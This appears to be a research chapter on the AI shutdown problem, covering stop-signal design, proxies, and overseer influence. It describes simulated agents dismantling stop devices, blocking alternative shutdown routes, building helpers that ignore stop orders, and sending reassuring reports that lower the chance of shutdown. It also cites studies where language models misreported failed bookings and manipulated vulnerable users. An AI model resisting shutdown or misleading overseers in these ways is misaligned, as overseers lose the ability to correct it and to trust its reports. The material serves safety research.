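Even when the designer picks the right signal, the equipment that sends it is still an ordinary object in the agent's environment. Holtman models an agent with an input terminal, which people can also use to send an emergency stop. One set of variables in the model represents the digital signal that reaches the agent's computer, and another represents the rest of the environment, including the terminal's atoms.

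The edit makes the agent indifferent to the signal, but the agent can still gain value from the device's material. An agent that makes paperclips could use the terminal for spare parts or melt it down for more paperclips. In the running example, suppose dismantling the stop device loses the agent 5 units of value but yields parts worth 6. Leaving the device alone is worth 100 and dismantling it is worth 100 − 5 + 6 = 101, so the agent dismantles it. The agent is not trying to avoid a stop, and it would dismantle any other object for the same net gain.

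The safe result in the running example therefore depends on the assumption that the AI loses more than it gains by interfering. Carey questioned this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper mainly about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Carey points out that an AI may just as realistically gain slightly by using a button's physical or computational resources for something else.

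In one set of Holtman's car-factory simulations, a 1 per cent gain in one step's output is enough to make the agent interfere with the button. The agent can press or disable the button at the third step, which multiplies that step's production by a fixed factor. When the factor is 0.99, the agent leaves the button alone. At 1.00 it is indifferent, and at 1.01 it always interferes, either by pressing the button early or by disabling it for the rest of the run.

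Most of Holtman's remedies make interference less worthwhile for the agent. One is putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap metal nearby. If the agent needs one set of parts and can buy it for 3, buying is worth 100 + 6 − 3 = 103, which is more than it gets from dismantling the device. But an agent that can always use more metal will still have a reason to take the terminal when the cheaper supply runs out. The designer also cannot simply write these facts into the planning model, because the learning system builds that model from what it observes. The terminal and the scrap heap have to be in the right places in reality, and the agent has to learn that they are.

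Another remedy is to make the agent stop unless it regularly receives a signed message from a remote operations centre giving it permission to continue. Cutting the line would then stop the agent instead of preventing a shutdown. To keep running against the overseers' wishes, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. If it stripped the equipment for parts, it would accidentally stop itself, and its owners would lose some production but would still have a way to stop it.

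The software and hardware that act on the signal need protection too. Holtman warns that an agent trying to raise the readings in its own input registers may push aside the components between those registers and the outputs, which could destroy the interlocks. The proposed defence caps the total reward from tampering at some amount B, surrounds the computer with intrusion sensors, and gives the agent a penalty of 200B if it is detected. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of evading the sensors then has an expected gain of at most 0.99B and an expected penalty of 2B, so it isn't worth trying.

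Large penalties make an agent harder to bribe, but they have side effects. In another of Holtman's simulations, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the part of its reward function that makes it indifferent to the button. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006. Holtman notes that an agent with a very large penalty may devote many resources to guarding against unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. It will also pay off anyone who threatens to alter its reward function, even if the threat is not very credible.

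Intervening earlier in the causal chain deals with the spare parts more directly, provided that the design includes a "stop" calculation. If the designer intervenes on the attempt to press the button, dismantling the button prevents the halt in that calculation and incurs a penalty of k. Dismantling is then worth 101 − k, against 100 for leaving the button alone, so any k above 1 protects the button. If the designer intervenes on the signal instead, the "stop" calculation delivers the signal whether or not the button exists, so dismantling is still worth 101 against 100.

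### Treating the button or the signal

The same choice came up in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, whose two subagents plan under opposite assumptions about the button. A commenter argued that both subagents expect to end up in control, so they will agree to copy the AI onto other systems. Each subagent is certain of the button's position but not of the signal that reports it, so it may want to manipulate the signal.

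The commenter replied that intervening on the signal instead would not help, because the subagents would then expect the signal to arrive regardless of the hardware. They would therefore have no reason to include the receiving equipment in their copies, and pressing the real button would do nothing to a copy without it.

Wentworth and Lorell answered that copying is a feature of the design as long as each copy also respects the shutdown signal. They added that the AI will interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent expects the button to end up in the position it wants, so a false reading can only hurt it.

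This is a good answer for an intervention on the button. Suppose a wiring fault has a 10 per cent chance of sending a stop when nobody has pressed the button. The subagent that assumes "not pressed" expects a payoff of 90 if it leaves the wiring alone and 95 if it disables the line. The subagent that assumes "pressed" needs the line to carry the order, so it vetoes disabling the line. Both can accept a repair, which lowers the payoff by 2 and gives the first subagent 98. The veto is essential because a planner with only the "not pressed" calculation would cut the line if the repair lowered the payoff by more than 5, although it would choose the repair here.

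The answer does not deal with an intervention on the signal. A copy may be willing to obey the signal but lack the hardware to receive it. If the planning model sets the signal directly for every copy, neither subagent will spend any resources on receivers. If it sets only the original's signal, the copies' receivers become a causal route that the intervention does not cover, and the subagent that assumes "no signal" would prefer the copies to have no receivers.

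The exchange is therefore a reason to intervene on the button rather than the signal. If the designer could find the overseers' decision in the model, intervening on that instead would also give the AI a reason to maintain the button itself.

### Obeying and actually stopping

At the other end of the chain, Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. Their definition of a shutdown problem includes the chain

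D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the request H, and D₂ is its decision whether to obey. S is whether the system *and any subagents* have shut down, and U is the human's utility.

They give two reasons for separating D₂ from S. An agent may decide to obey and still fail to shut down, because it has already built subagents that don't follow orders. The overseers may also shut a system down without its cooperation, for example by unplugging a robot, in which case the request overrides D₂. Their main example is a chatbot that tries to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might close the conversation on request and then open a new chat window to continue it.

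In the running example, suppose the agent can build either a helper that adds 10 to its score but ignores stop orders, or one that obeys them but adds only 8. If the shutdown reward depends on D₂, the agent builds the helper that ignores orders and scores 110 instead of 108, because the agent itself can still halt when told to. If the reward depends on S, the agent loses k in the "stop" calculation by building that helper, so it builds the obedient one whenever k exceeds 2.

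Carey and Everitt therefore define obedience by the outcome, as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means that everything has shut down. They also describe a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent never keep running after a request that actually occurs. An agent that prevents every request meets this condition automatically.

Whether an agent meets even the stronger definition depends on which step in the chain H represents. An agent that has cut the stop line still shuts down as required if H stands for the signal at its computer, because the intervention places the signal beyond the cut. If H stands for the overseers' attempt to send the order, the cut line blocks the order and the agent fails the test.

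An agent can similarly get credit for stopping based on the wrong variable. A commenter on *Stop button* pointed out that the agent in that design has a strong incentive to disconnect the button's wires, or build a copy without them. It could then press the button and carry on with its normal task, which satisfies both parts of its objective if a pressed button counts as a stop.

Which signal a helper machine responds to also matters, as a dispute over Holtman's car factory shows. In one simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line whose controller either obeys or ignores a stop signal *from the main agent*, at the same cost. Holtman reports that the agent with the basic correction for indifference has no preference between the two. A co-author of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* objected that such an agent would prefer the machine that ignores stops. The example in the objection,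 however, was a machine that responds to *the button itself* and switches from petrol to electric cars when someone presses it.

Each claim appears to be right about its own example. The agent plans as if its original reward will continue after the button is pressed, so in its planning calculation it never sends the second line a stop signal, and the line's ability to obey one doesn't reduce the reward the agent expects. But the calculation still includes the button press. A machine that watches the button would then switch to cars worth 1 instead of 2, so the agent prefers a machine that doesn't watch it.

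The penalty term Holtman uses for the maintenance problem helps here too. It applies if the agent could no longer achieve a minimum score after the button press, and it leads the simulated agent to build the line that obeys. But the reward after the press subtracts points only for finished petrol cars. If the new line makes petrol *engines*, it can run forever without the agent losing points, so none of the tested agents has a reason to make it stoppable.

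Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want helpers they can redirect, because the agents' plans may change, and the 2019 proofs rely on this expectation. The 2021 paper describes the general problem of stopping subagents as unsolved. A penalty for unstoppable subagents would need precise definitions of "subagent" and "stopped", and Holtman gives an example where these are hard to find. An agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, and it uses the engines in its cars. When the overseers press the button, the agent can end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether stopping properly also requires it to disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

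## Treating a proxy as the stop signal

A designer could easily expose the misplaced log entry by writing a false entry and seeing that the machine didn't halt. A proxy is a variable that matches the stop event in all or nearly all of the recorded data but can stop matching it when conditions change. It can pass the test that exposed the log entry.

Suppose the overseers have always ordered stops from a terminal in the control room. The agent's learning system forms a variable that turns on when the terminal sends a stop message, and the designer mistakes it for the stop variable. In tests, sending a message halts the machine and blocking one prevents the halt. Then builders close the control room for a month, so the overseers start phoning a technician, who cuts the power.

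No recorded stop has gone through the phone, so the data can't distinguish "the terminal sent a message" from "the overseers ordered a stop". In the earlier case of the button and the remote command, both routes were already in use, and a full causal graph would have shown them.

### Missed stops and false stops

A proxy misses a stop if it stays off when the overseers order one, as happens when they give the order by phone. It registers a false stop if it turns on without an order, for example because of a fault in the terminal. The consequences of either error depend on whether the proxy is in the planning model or in the detector, which is the part of the real agent that triggers the halt.

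| Location of the proxy | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The agent keeps running after an order | The agent halts without an order |
| Planning model | The agent gains by blocking orders that the proxy doesn't cover | The agent has no reason to prevent false alarms |

In Holtman's agent with safety interlocks, the detector is a function that checks whether someone has pressed the button. If it misses a press, the agent keeps running, which could be disastrous. But a plan doesn't score higher for causing a miss, because in the planning model a press doesn't stop the agent. A second detector would make accidental misses rarer.

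A proxy for the stop signal in the planning model gives the agent a motive to block the real order. Suppose the designer sets the terminal's message to "not sent" while the control room is closed, and the overseers will phone the technician with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the world model includes the phone and the power switch, and that blocking the phone lowers the agent's utility by 5. The agent's expected utility is then 95 if it blocks the phone and 70 if it doesn't, so it blocks the phone. A second detector doesn't help, because the order never reaches it.

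When the agent plans with a model in which the stop message is never sent, false stops mostly waste effort. Suppose the terminal has the wiring fault from the earlier example, which sends a false stop 10 per cent of the time and is worth repairing even though the repair lowers the score by 2. In the planning model, the score is 100 without the repair and 98 with it, so the agent doesn't repair the fault. This is a milder failure than blocking the phone, although overseers who keep losing work to false alarms may eventually disconnect the detector.

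### Why data may not identify the stop event

Let A be the hypothesis that the machine halts because the overseers order it to, by whatever means, and B the hypothesis that it halts because the terminal sends a message. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the learning system has seen the data:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If both hypotheses predict every recorded halt equally well, the last factor is 1. The odds after a million runs are then the same as before the first, so the learner's initial preferences determine which variable it uses.

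*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about goals. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. If the two goals diverge sharply in other conditions, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

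They apply this to an agent that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges its answers correct. Such an agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some in other conditions. If the evaluator did make mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict, every fully capable agent will predict the verdict.

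Stop labels raise the same difficulty. If people mark recorded runs as "stop" or "no stop", a learner can fit the marks with a variable for the stop order itself or one for what the labeller would notice. The theorem for error-free training shows only that the data don't rule out the wrong variable, not how likely a learner is to use it.

Holtman describes a more radical way for a model to fit the data and still be wrong. The learned model is a function that predicts the next state s′ from a state s and an action a. The agent's record contains only the combinations of s, a and s′ that have occurred. One can usually construct a function that scores very well on this record without using a. One such function is a giant lookup table that stores the state that followed each recorded state. Another contains a model of the agent's own computer and uses this modelled computer, instead of a, to drive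 the machinery.

If a planner's model predicted the same outcome for every action, the planner would have no reason to prefer one action over another. A model that made this mistake only after a stop would be more dangerous. Holtman's agent does nothing once it has stopped, so in the record, the machinery is always idle after the button is pressed. The record fits a model in which the machinery is idle because the agent does nothing, but it also fits one in which pressing the button idles the machinery whatever the agent does. With the second model, the stop button works in the planning world even though the designer left the interlocks out of it, so the agent again compares 70 with 95 and disables the line.

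Holtman's remedy is a stricter standard for the learned model. Let sr(S) be the list of sensor readings in a real state S, and srp(S) the matching list in a state of the planning model. For every starting state and every action, the model must satisfy

P(sr(S₀, real) ≈ srp(S₀, model)) = 1 and P(sr(S₁, real) ≈ srp(S₁, model)) = 1

where S₀ is the state before the action and S₁ the state after it. The modelled readings must therefore match the real ones at both times, to within some tolerance. The lookup table and the modelled computer both fail, because "every action" includes actions that the agent has never tried in that state. For the same reason, nobody can confirm from the record alone that a model meets the standard.

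The standard also covers only the readings, and Holtman notes that the rest of the model may be almost a black box. A model could predict the terminal's messages perfectly without determining whether a given message is an order, so the designer would still have to find the stop event among the readings.

Holtman relies on random exploration and a preference for simple models to produce a model that works beyond the recorded cases. An agent that sometimes acts at random records more combinations of states and actions. A preference for compact functions works against the lookup table, which grows with every new state. Holtman expects this preference to "usually" produce a model that responds correctly to the agent's actions when the record is large, especially if it includes random exploration.

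The record probably contains no actions other than stopping after a stop order, because an agent that explored then would not have stopped. Holtman also recommends turning off fully random actions whenever something breaches the safety zone around the agent's computer. This is sensible because a random movement could damage an interlock, but it leaves the least data about what happens around the safety equipment. The agent's random actions also do little to vary how the overseers give their orders. If the terminal and the orders disagree in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1000) that 1,000 independent runs will include no disagreement.

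A preference for simplicity may even favour the proxy, because "the terminal sent a message" is a much shorter rule than "someone entitled to stop the agent tried to do so".

### Why a planner finds the exceptions

A proxy's accuracy depends on which cases are averaged, so a proxy that is right under 99 per cent of an agent's available plans can still be wrong under every plan the agent carries out. Suppose an agent has 100 plans. Under 99 of them the proxy stays accurate, and each is worth 100. The last plan saves money by moving the overseers to an office without a terminal, so the proxy no longer registers their orders. That plan is worth 101, so the agent always picks it.

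This result requires a link between breaking the proxy and scoring well. If scores were unrelated to the proxy, the bad plan would score best only about one time in a hundred. Intervening on a proxy creates such a link because real stops that the proxy doesn't cover can still affect value, so any plan that prevents them scores higher. In the example, a 1 per cent advantage is enough to produce the result.

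The danger also grows with the number of plans the agent considers. If one plan in a hundred breaks the proxy, a planner that draws 10 plans at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. With 100 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is above 99.9 per cent. A proxy that works with a weak planner may therefore fail with a stronger one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about training objectives, using the example of a model whose code passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input.

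*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes a related definition from the reward hacking literature to Skalse and colleagues. A proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the strictly higher proxy reward has the strictly lower true reward. One such pair is enough, however accurate the proxy is on average. The planner's score in the example is hackable if the overseers value being able to stop the agent at more than the one point saved.

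Holtman proposes a decoy that uses this selection. Intrusion sensors and a penalty already protect the agent's computer. The designer adds a button elsewhere that gives more reward than any tampering could, and guards it with similar sensors and a smaller penalty that still exceeds the button's reward. An agent that discovers an easy way to fool the sensors should then press the button first, which triggers an interlock that the planning model omits. The decoy works only if the same trick defeats both sets of sensors and the agent lacks the resources to attack both places at once.

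### Experiments on learned agents

No overseer gives a stop order in any of the experiments below, so they apply to stop signals only by analogy. Holtman's car-factory simulations do have a stop button, but the agent has a perfect world model, so it cannot mistake a proxy for the actual stop signal.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, an early demonstration of this problem, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive by copying a human. If its camera view includes the dashboard, the network may learn to brake only when the brake light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on. To test for such errors, they trained pairs of networks on the same expert demonstrations of standard control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair could also see the expert's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small symbol on the screen. In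 Pong, the network with this extra information had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the other network, but scored worse when it played.

They found the same pattern in another team's driving results. A network with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's recorded actions better than one without. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Similarly, the stop variable that best fits past stops may be the wrong one to choose.

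*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained by reward stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In the game CoinRun, the agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

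Two parts of the same agent learned different proxies. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. A detector and a planning model that learn from the same stops might likewise learn different proxies.

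It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests it was following colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in similar mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different goal, so later training on the right stop event might not erase an earlier proxy.

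Language models show related effects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always solved grid mazes in which a key opened a door. The key still influenced the agent's behaviour in mazes where it had no use. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case by teaching a small model to imitate two characters, each of which answered questions under one label and refused under the other. Further training on questions with label A raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but cut accuracy on the same questions with label B to zero. This shows that good training results can coexist with total failure elsewhere, but not that such failures are common in models not built to fail.

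Some recent work tests world models directly, which is closer to Holtman's argument about ignored actions. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of experts pushing a block to a target. Experts far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a model can predict what comes next without using the action. The models did poorly when the new task was to avoid the block, although each position and movement was familiar on its own. Models that received exact positions instead of images also did worse on the new task, so poor vision was not the only cause. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) identifies a common training objective that a model can satisfy while ignoring its action input.

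Other world models do use the actions they are given, but ordinary accuracy scores barely show it. In *Does the Action Matter?*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) trained models to forecast street scenes about half a second ahead. On one dataset, a model given the car's action (its speed and turning rate) scored 59.5 per cent on a measure of overlap with the real scene, only 2.5 points more than a model without it. When the first model was given an action from a different drive, its score fell to 36.3. The researchers also tested a "stop" command, but it was an action by the car, not an order from an overseer. Substituting actions in the same way could show whether a planning model still responds to them after a stop.

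The nearest analogy to a missed order is perhaps a robot that fails to follow a spoken or written instruction. *LangForce* (2026) compares a robot policy that receives instructions with one that sees only camera images. The camera-only policy fitted the training data almost as well (an error of 0.13 against 0.08) but had close to zero success in new simulated scenes. According to *APT* (2026), benchmark studies find that most models of this type treat an instruction as a label for a known task rather than a description of what to do. Such a robot might obey "stop" in every familiar setting but miss it in a new one.

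More varied training helps if it includes cases in which the proxy and the goal disagree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that if such cases are rare enough, an agent that always follows the proxy can still come within the training method's margin of error. In their experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of levels. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mouse from following the dish.

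They also tried methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner task, 1 per cent was then enough for all of these methods. But one did worse than standard training on a harder task because it misjudged the best possible score. The methods could not amplify cases that never arose unless they could create new ones by editing levels.

For a stop signal, the designers would have to stage orders that bypass the terminal and make sure the training reward counts them as real stops. They can do this only for routes they have thought of, such as the phone.

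## Influence on overseers that the model leaves out

When the control room closed, the agent blocked the phone because its world model included the phone and the designer's edit didn't cover it. An agent whose model lacked the phone would have had no reason to touch it. But agents also affect their overseers in ways nobody thinks of as controls. An agent's progress reports, its answers to questions and how often it asks for help all influence what the overseers believe when they decide whether to order a stop.

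The planning model can treat a route from the agent's actions to its overseers in three ways.

| Status of the route | Example | Effect on the agent's plans |
|---|---|---|
| In the model and cut | Arguing the overseers out of a request that the edit has fixed | The agent gains nothing by using the route |
| In the model but left open | The phone, or a threat that works better once the button is out of reach | The agent uses the route if it pays |
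| Missing from the model | The tone of the agent's reports | The agent does not plan to use the route, but its actions still have effects through it |

An unmodelled channel is a route of influence missing from the model. A planner cannot aim at an effect it doesn't represent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a version of this, showing that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path to value. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that intent is judged using a graph of the agent's beliefs, whereas incentives are judged using a graph of reality. An agent can therefore gain by influencing its overseers without intending to influence them. This matters because planning is not the only process that shapes what an agent does.

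### An incentive hidden by a missing arrow

Carey gives an example of two models that predict the same utility for every action but imply different incentives. An agent sets D to 0 or 1, and another variable, W, copies D. In the first model, the utility is U = W + D. In the second, it is U = 2D, and no arrow runs from W to U. Both models predict a utility of 0 when D = 0 and 2 when D = 1, so nobody can tell from a record of actions and results which model is right.

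The two models make different predictions only if something sets W independently of D. If the agent chooses D = 1 and an intervention holds W at 0, the utility is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Half of the agent's gain passes through W in the first model, which gives the agent an incentive to control W that is absent from the second model. Both graphs still count as causal by an older standard from decision analysis, which requires only that everything the decision affects is downstream of it.

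In the shutdown case, let D = 1 be a reassuring report and let W be the overseers' confidence in the agent. Suppose the first model is true and writing a reassuring report carries a penalty of 1.5. Writing one is then worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, against 0 for a plain report. The designer tries to remove this incentive by setting W to 0 in the planning model. If the agent plans with the first model, a reassuring report is now worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent writes a plain one. If it plans with the second model, where W has no effect on U, a reassuring report is still worth 0.5, so the agent writes one.

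In the second case, the designer edited the right variable, and the graph has no path to value through it. The agent has learned that reassuring reports lead to better results, but not why. To find the missing arrow, the designer could replace some of the reassuring reports with plain ones before the overseers see them. If the results get worse, the overseers' confidence affects them. However, a designer would probably run this test only if they already suspected that it did.

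The way an analyst draws the agent can also hide an incentive. Carey considers a Q-learner, a program that estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws it as an agent pursuing the real reward, the next state of the world lies on a causal path to what the agent values. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest estimate, the path ends at the estimate, and the effect on the next state counts as a side effect. The machine is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the world may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

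### Selection without a plan

Training can favour influence on the overseers even when the planner rates the options equally. Suppose the agent in the running example can write plain reports or reassuring ones. The overseers order a stop in 30 per cent of runs with plain reports and 10 per cent with reassuring ones. The planning model has no arrow from the tone of a report to the overseers, so both styles are worth 100 under "no stop".

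The developers train many versions of the agent and keep those that finish the most jobs. Versions that write plain reports finish 70 jobs on average, and versions that write reassuring reports finish 90. If the two styles start out equally common and each version is copied in proportion to its score, the reassuring share rises to 90/160, or about 56 per cent, after one round and to above 92 per cent after ten. This happens without any planner representing the effect of a reassuring report. Editing the planning model would not have prevented it, because the developers select versions by their actual results.

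Discarding the stopped runs doesn't help. Out of 100 runs in each style, 70 plain ones and 90 reassuring ones remain, so an agent that learns by imitating the remaining runs still learns to reassure. The developers could instead apply utility indifference to the training process by giving every stopped run the reward of 100 it would have earned, so that the two styles tie. But overseers often stop an agent because it is doing something wrong, and this would reward the wrongdoing too.

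Selection can act only on choices that the planner has not already settled. If the planning model deducted 5 points for a reassuring report, the planner would score a plain report at 100 and a reassuring one at 95, and would write plain reports. Even then, a version whose model happened to underestimate the deduction would write reassuring reports and finish more jobs, so training could favour the less accurate model.

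In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this kind of effect in experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it no matter how long it trained, and they warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

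One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the learner's present reward but subtracts 1 from its next reward. The learner counts only the present reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still counted only its present reward.

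This happened even when the selection step used the reward from a single move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one move earlier, so its present reward tends to be higher. They found that the same correlation can mislead a Q-learner without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

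The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. In most versions of the game this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen in ordinary training, though it stayed as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every move. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further, and context swapping did not work well against this. It would also do little to discourage reassuring reports to overseers, because the agent benefits from such a report within the same run. To remove that benefit, the developers would have to swap the agent out between its report and the overseers' decision.

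Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into these toy environments, so the results do not measure how common the effect is elsewhere. However, they show that making an agent short-sighted, or leaving a variable out of its objective, does not determine what the agent learns in training.

### Path-specific objectives and side effects

Causal indifference belongs to a wider family of designs that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. The calculation gives the delicate part the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

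In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to take the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It has no motive to push the person in or to prevent them from falling in.

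The method is safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. The delicate variable in their own experiment, users' preferences, is not stable, because users in the simulated recommender from the earlier study become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in these preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but did not stop it, and even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift.

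Overseers' confidence is probably unstable in this sense, since nearly any report will change it. Farquhar and colleagues note that one example can prove instability, but stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree. The default is also hard to establish, because the designer has to estimate what the overseers would have believed if the agent had behaved differently. Over more than one time step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the effects along selected paths.

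Carey's thesis offers a test for side effects. An agent has an "impact incentive" on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable away from a baseline, whether or not the agent gains by moving it. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no arrow connects the variable to the utility. In Carey's missing-arrow example, this test flags W in both models, so it catches a case that the test for paths to value misses. The test fails if the graph also omits the arrow from the agent's action to the overseers.

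One could instead penalise the agent for moving the overseers' beliefs away from the baseline. Carey points out that such a penalty gives the agent a reason to control the variable to keep it from changing. This would be bad for a stop signal, because if overseers had good reason to become alarmed, their beliefs would move away from the baseline and the agent would gain by calming them.

### Language models and the people who rate them

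Developers often train language models on people's ratings, so the raters may be a channel of influence that the world model leaves out. The studies below concern approval or persuasion rather than stop orders, but a person who wrongly approves of an answer might also wrongly let an agent continue.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning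 the weather in New York. The model did not need to plan any of this, because the training method only sampled answers and reinforced the ones that users liked.

The influence can also be selective. In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible, and hints about each user's character appeared in the conversation. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. A check on 50 users chosen at random would miss the susceptible group entirely about 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. All the users were simulated, so the study shows that this kind of training can teach a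 model to mislead, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a second model that predicts human ratings. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to judge answers about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge computer programs. Evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the output after RLHF, but its correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering conditions, they accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent before RLHF.

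These numbers are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, and they distinguish paid annotators' ratings from the user ratings that Williams and colleagues studied. Carroll also worked on that study. The critique does not settle how much ordinary training on annotators' ratings teaches models to mislead.

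Models' tendency to agree with users is well documented, but its cause is unclear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews the evidence that training on ratings increases this tendency. It finds that most of this evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. A developer who wants to remove the influence needs to know which of the two to change.

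Tests for manipulation in one setting are a poor guide to behavior in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments and ranked them by how often they manipulated. The rankings from different environments were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misstate what they would do next, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misstate a fact. This suggests that an agent's reports on its own work might become least reliable on the hardest tasks, which overseers also find hardest to check.

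*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a language model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The second measure is especially necessary for unmodelled channels, because a report can change an overseer's decision without any recognisable manipulation.

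### What vigilance requires

Whether such influence defeats a stop depends on how the overseers respond to it. If I stands for what the overseers know, Carey and Everitt's condition for vigilance is

if E[U | I] < E[U with shutdown | I], then H = 0

U is the humans' own utility, and H = 0 is again a request to stop. Vigilant overseers always request a stop when their information warrants one, though they may also request unnecessary stops. The expected values depend on how the agent actually behaves, including how it writes its reports.

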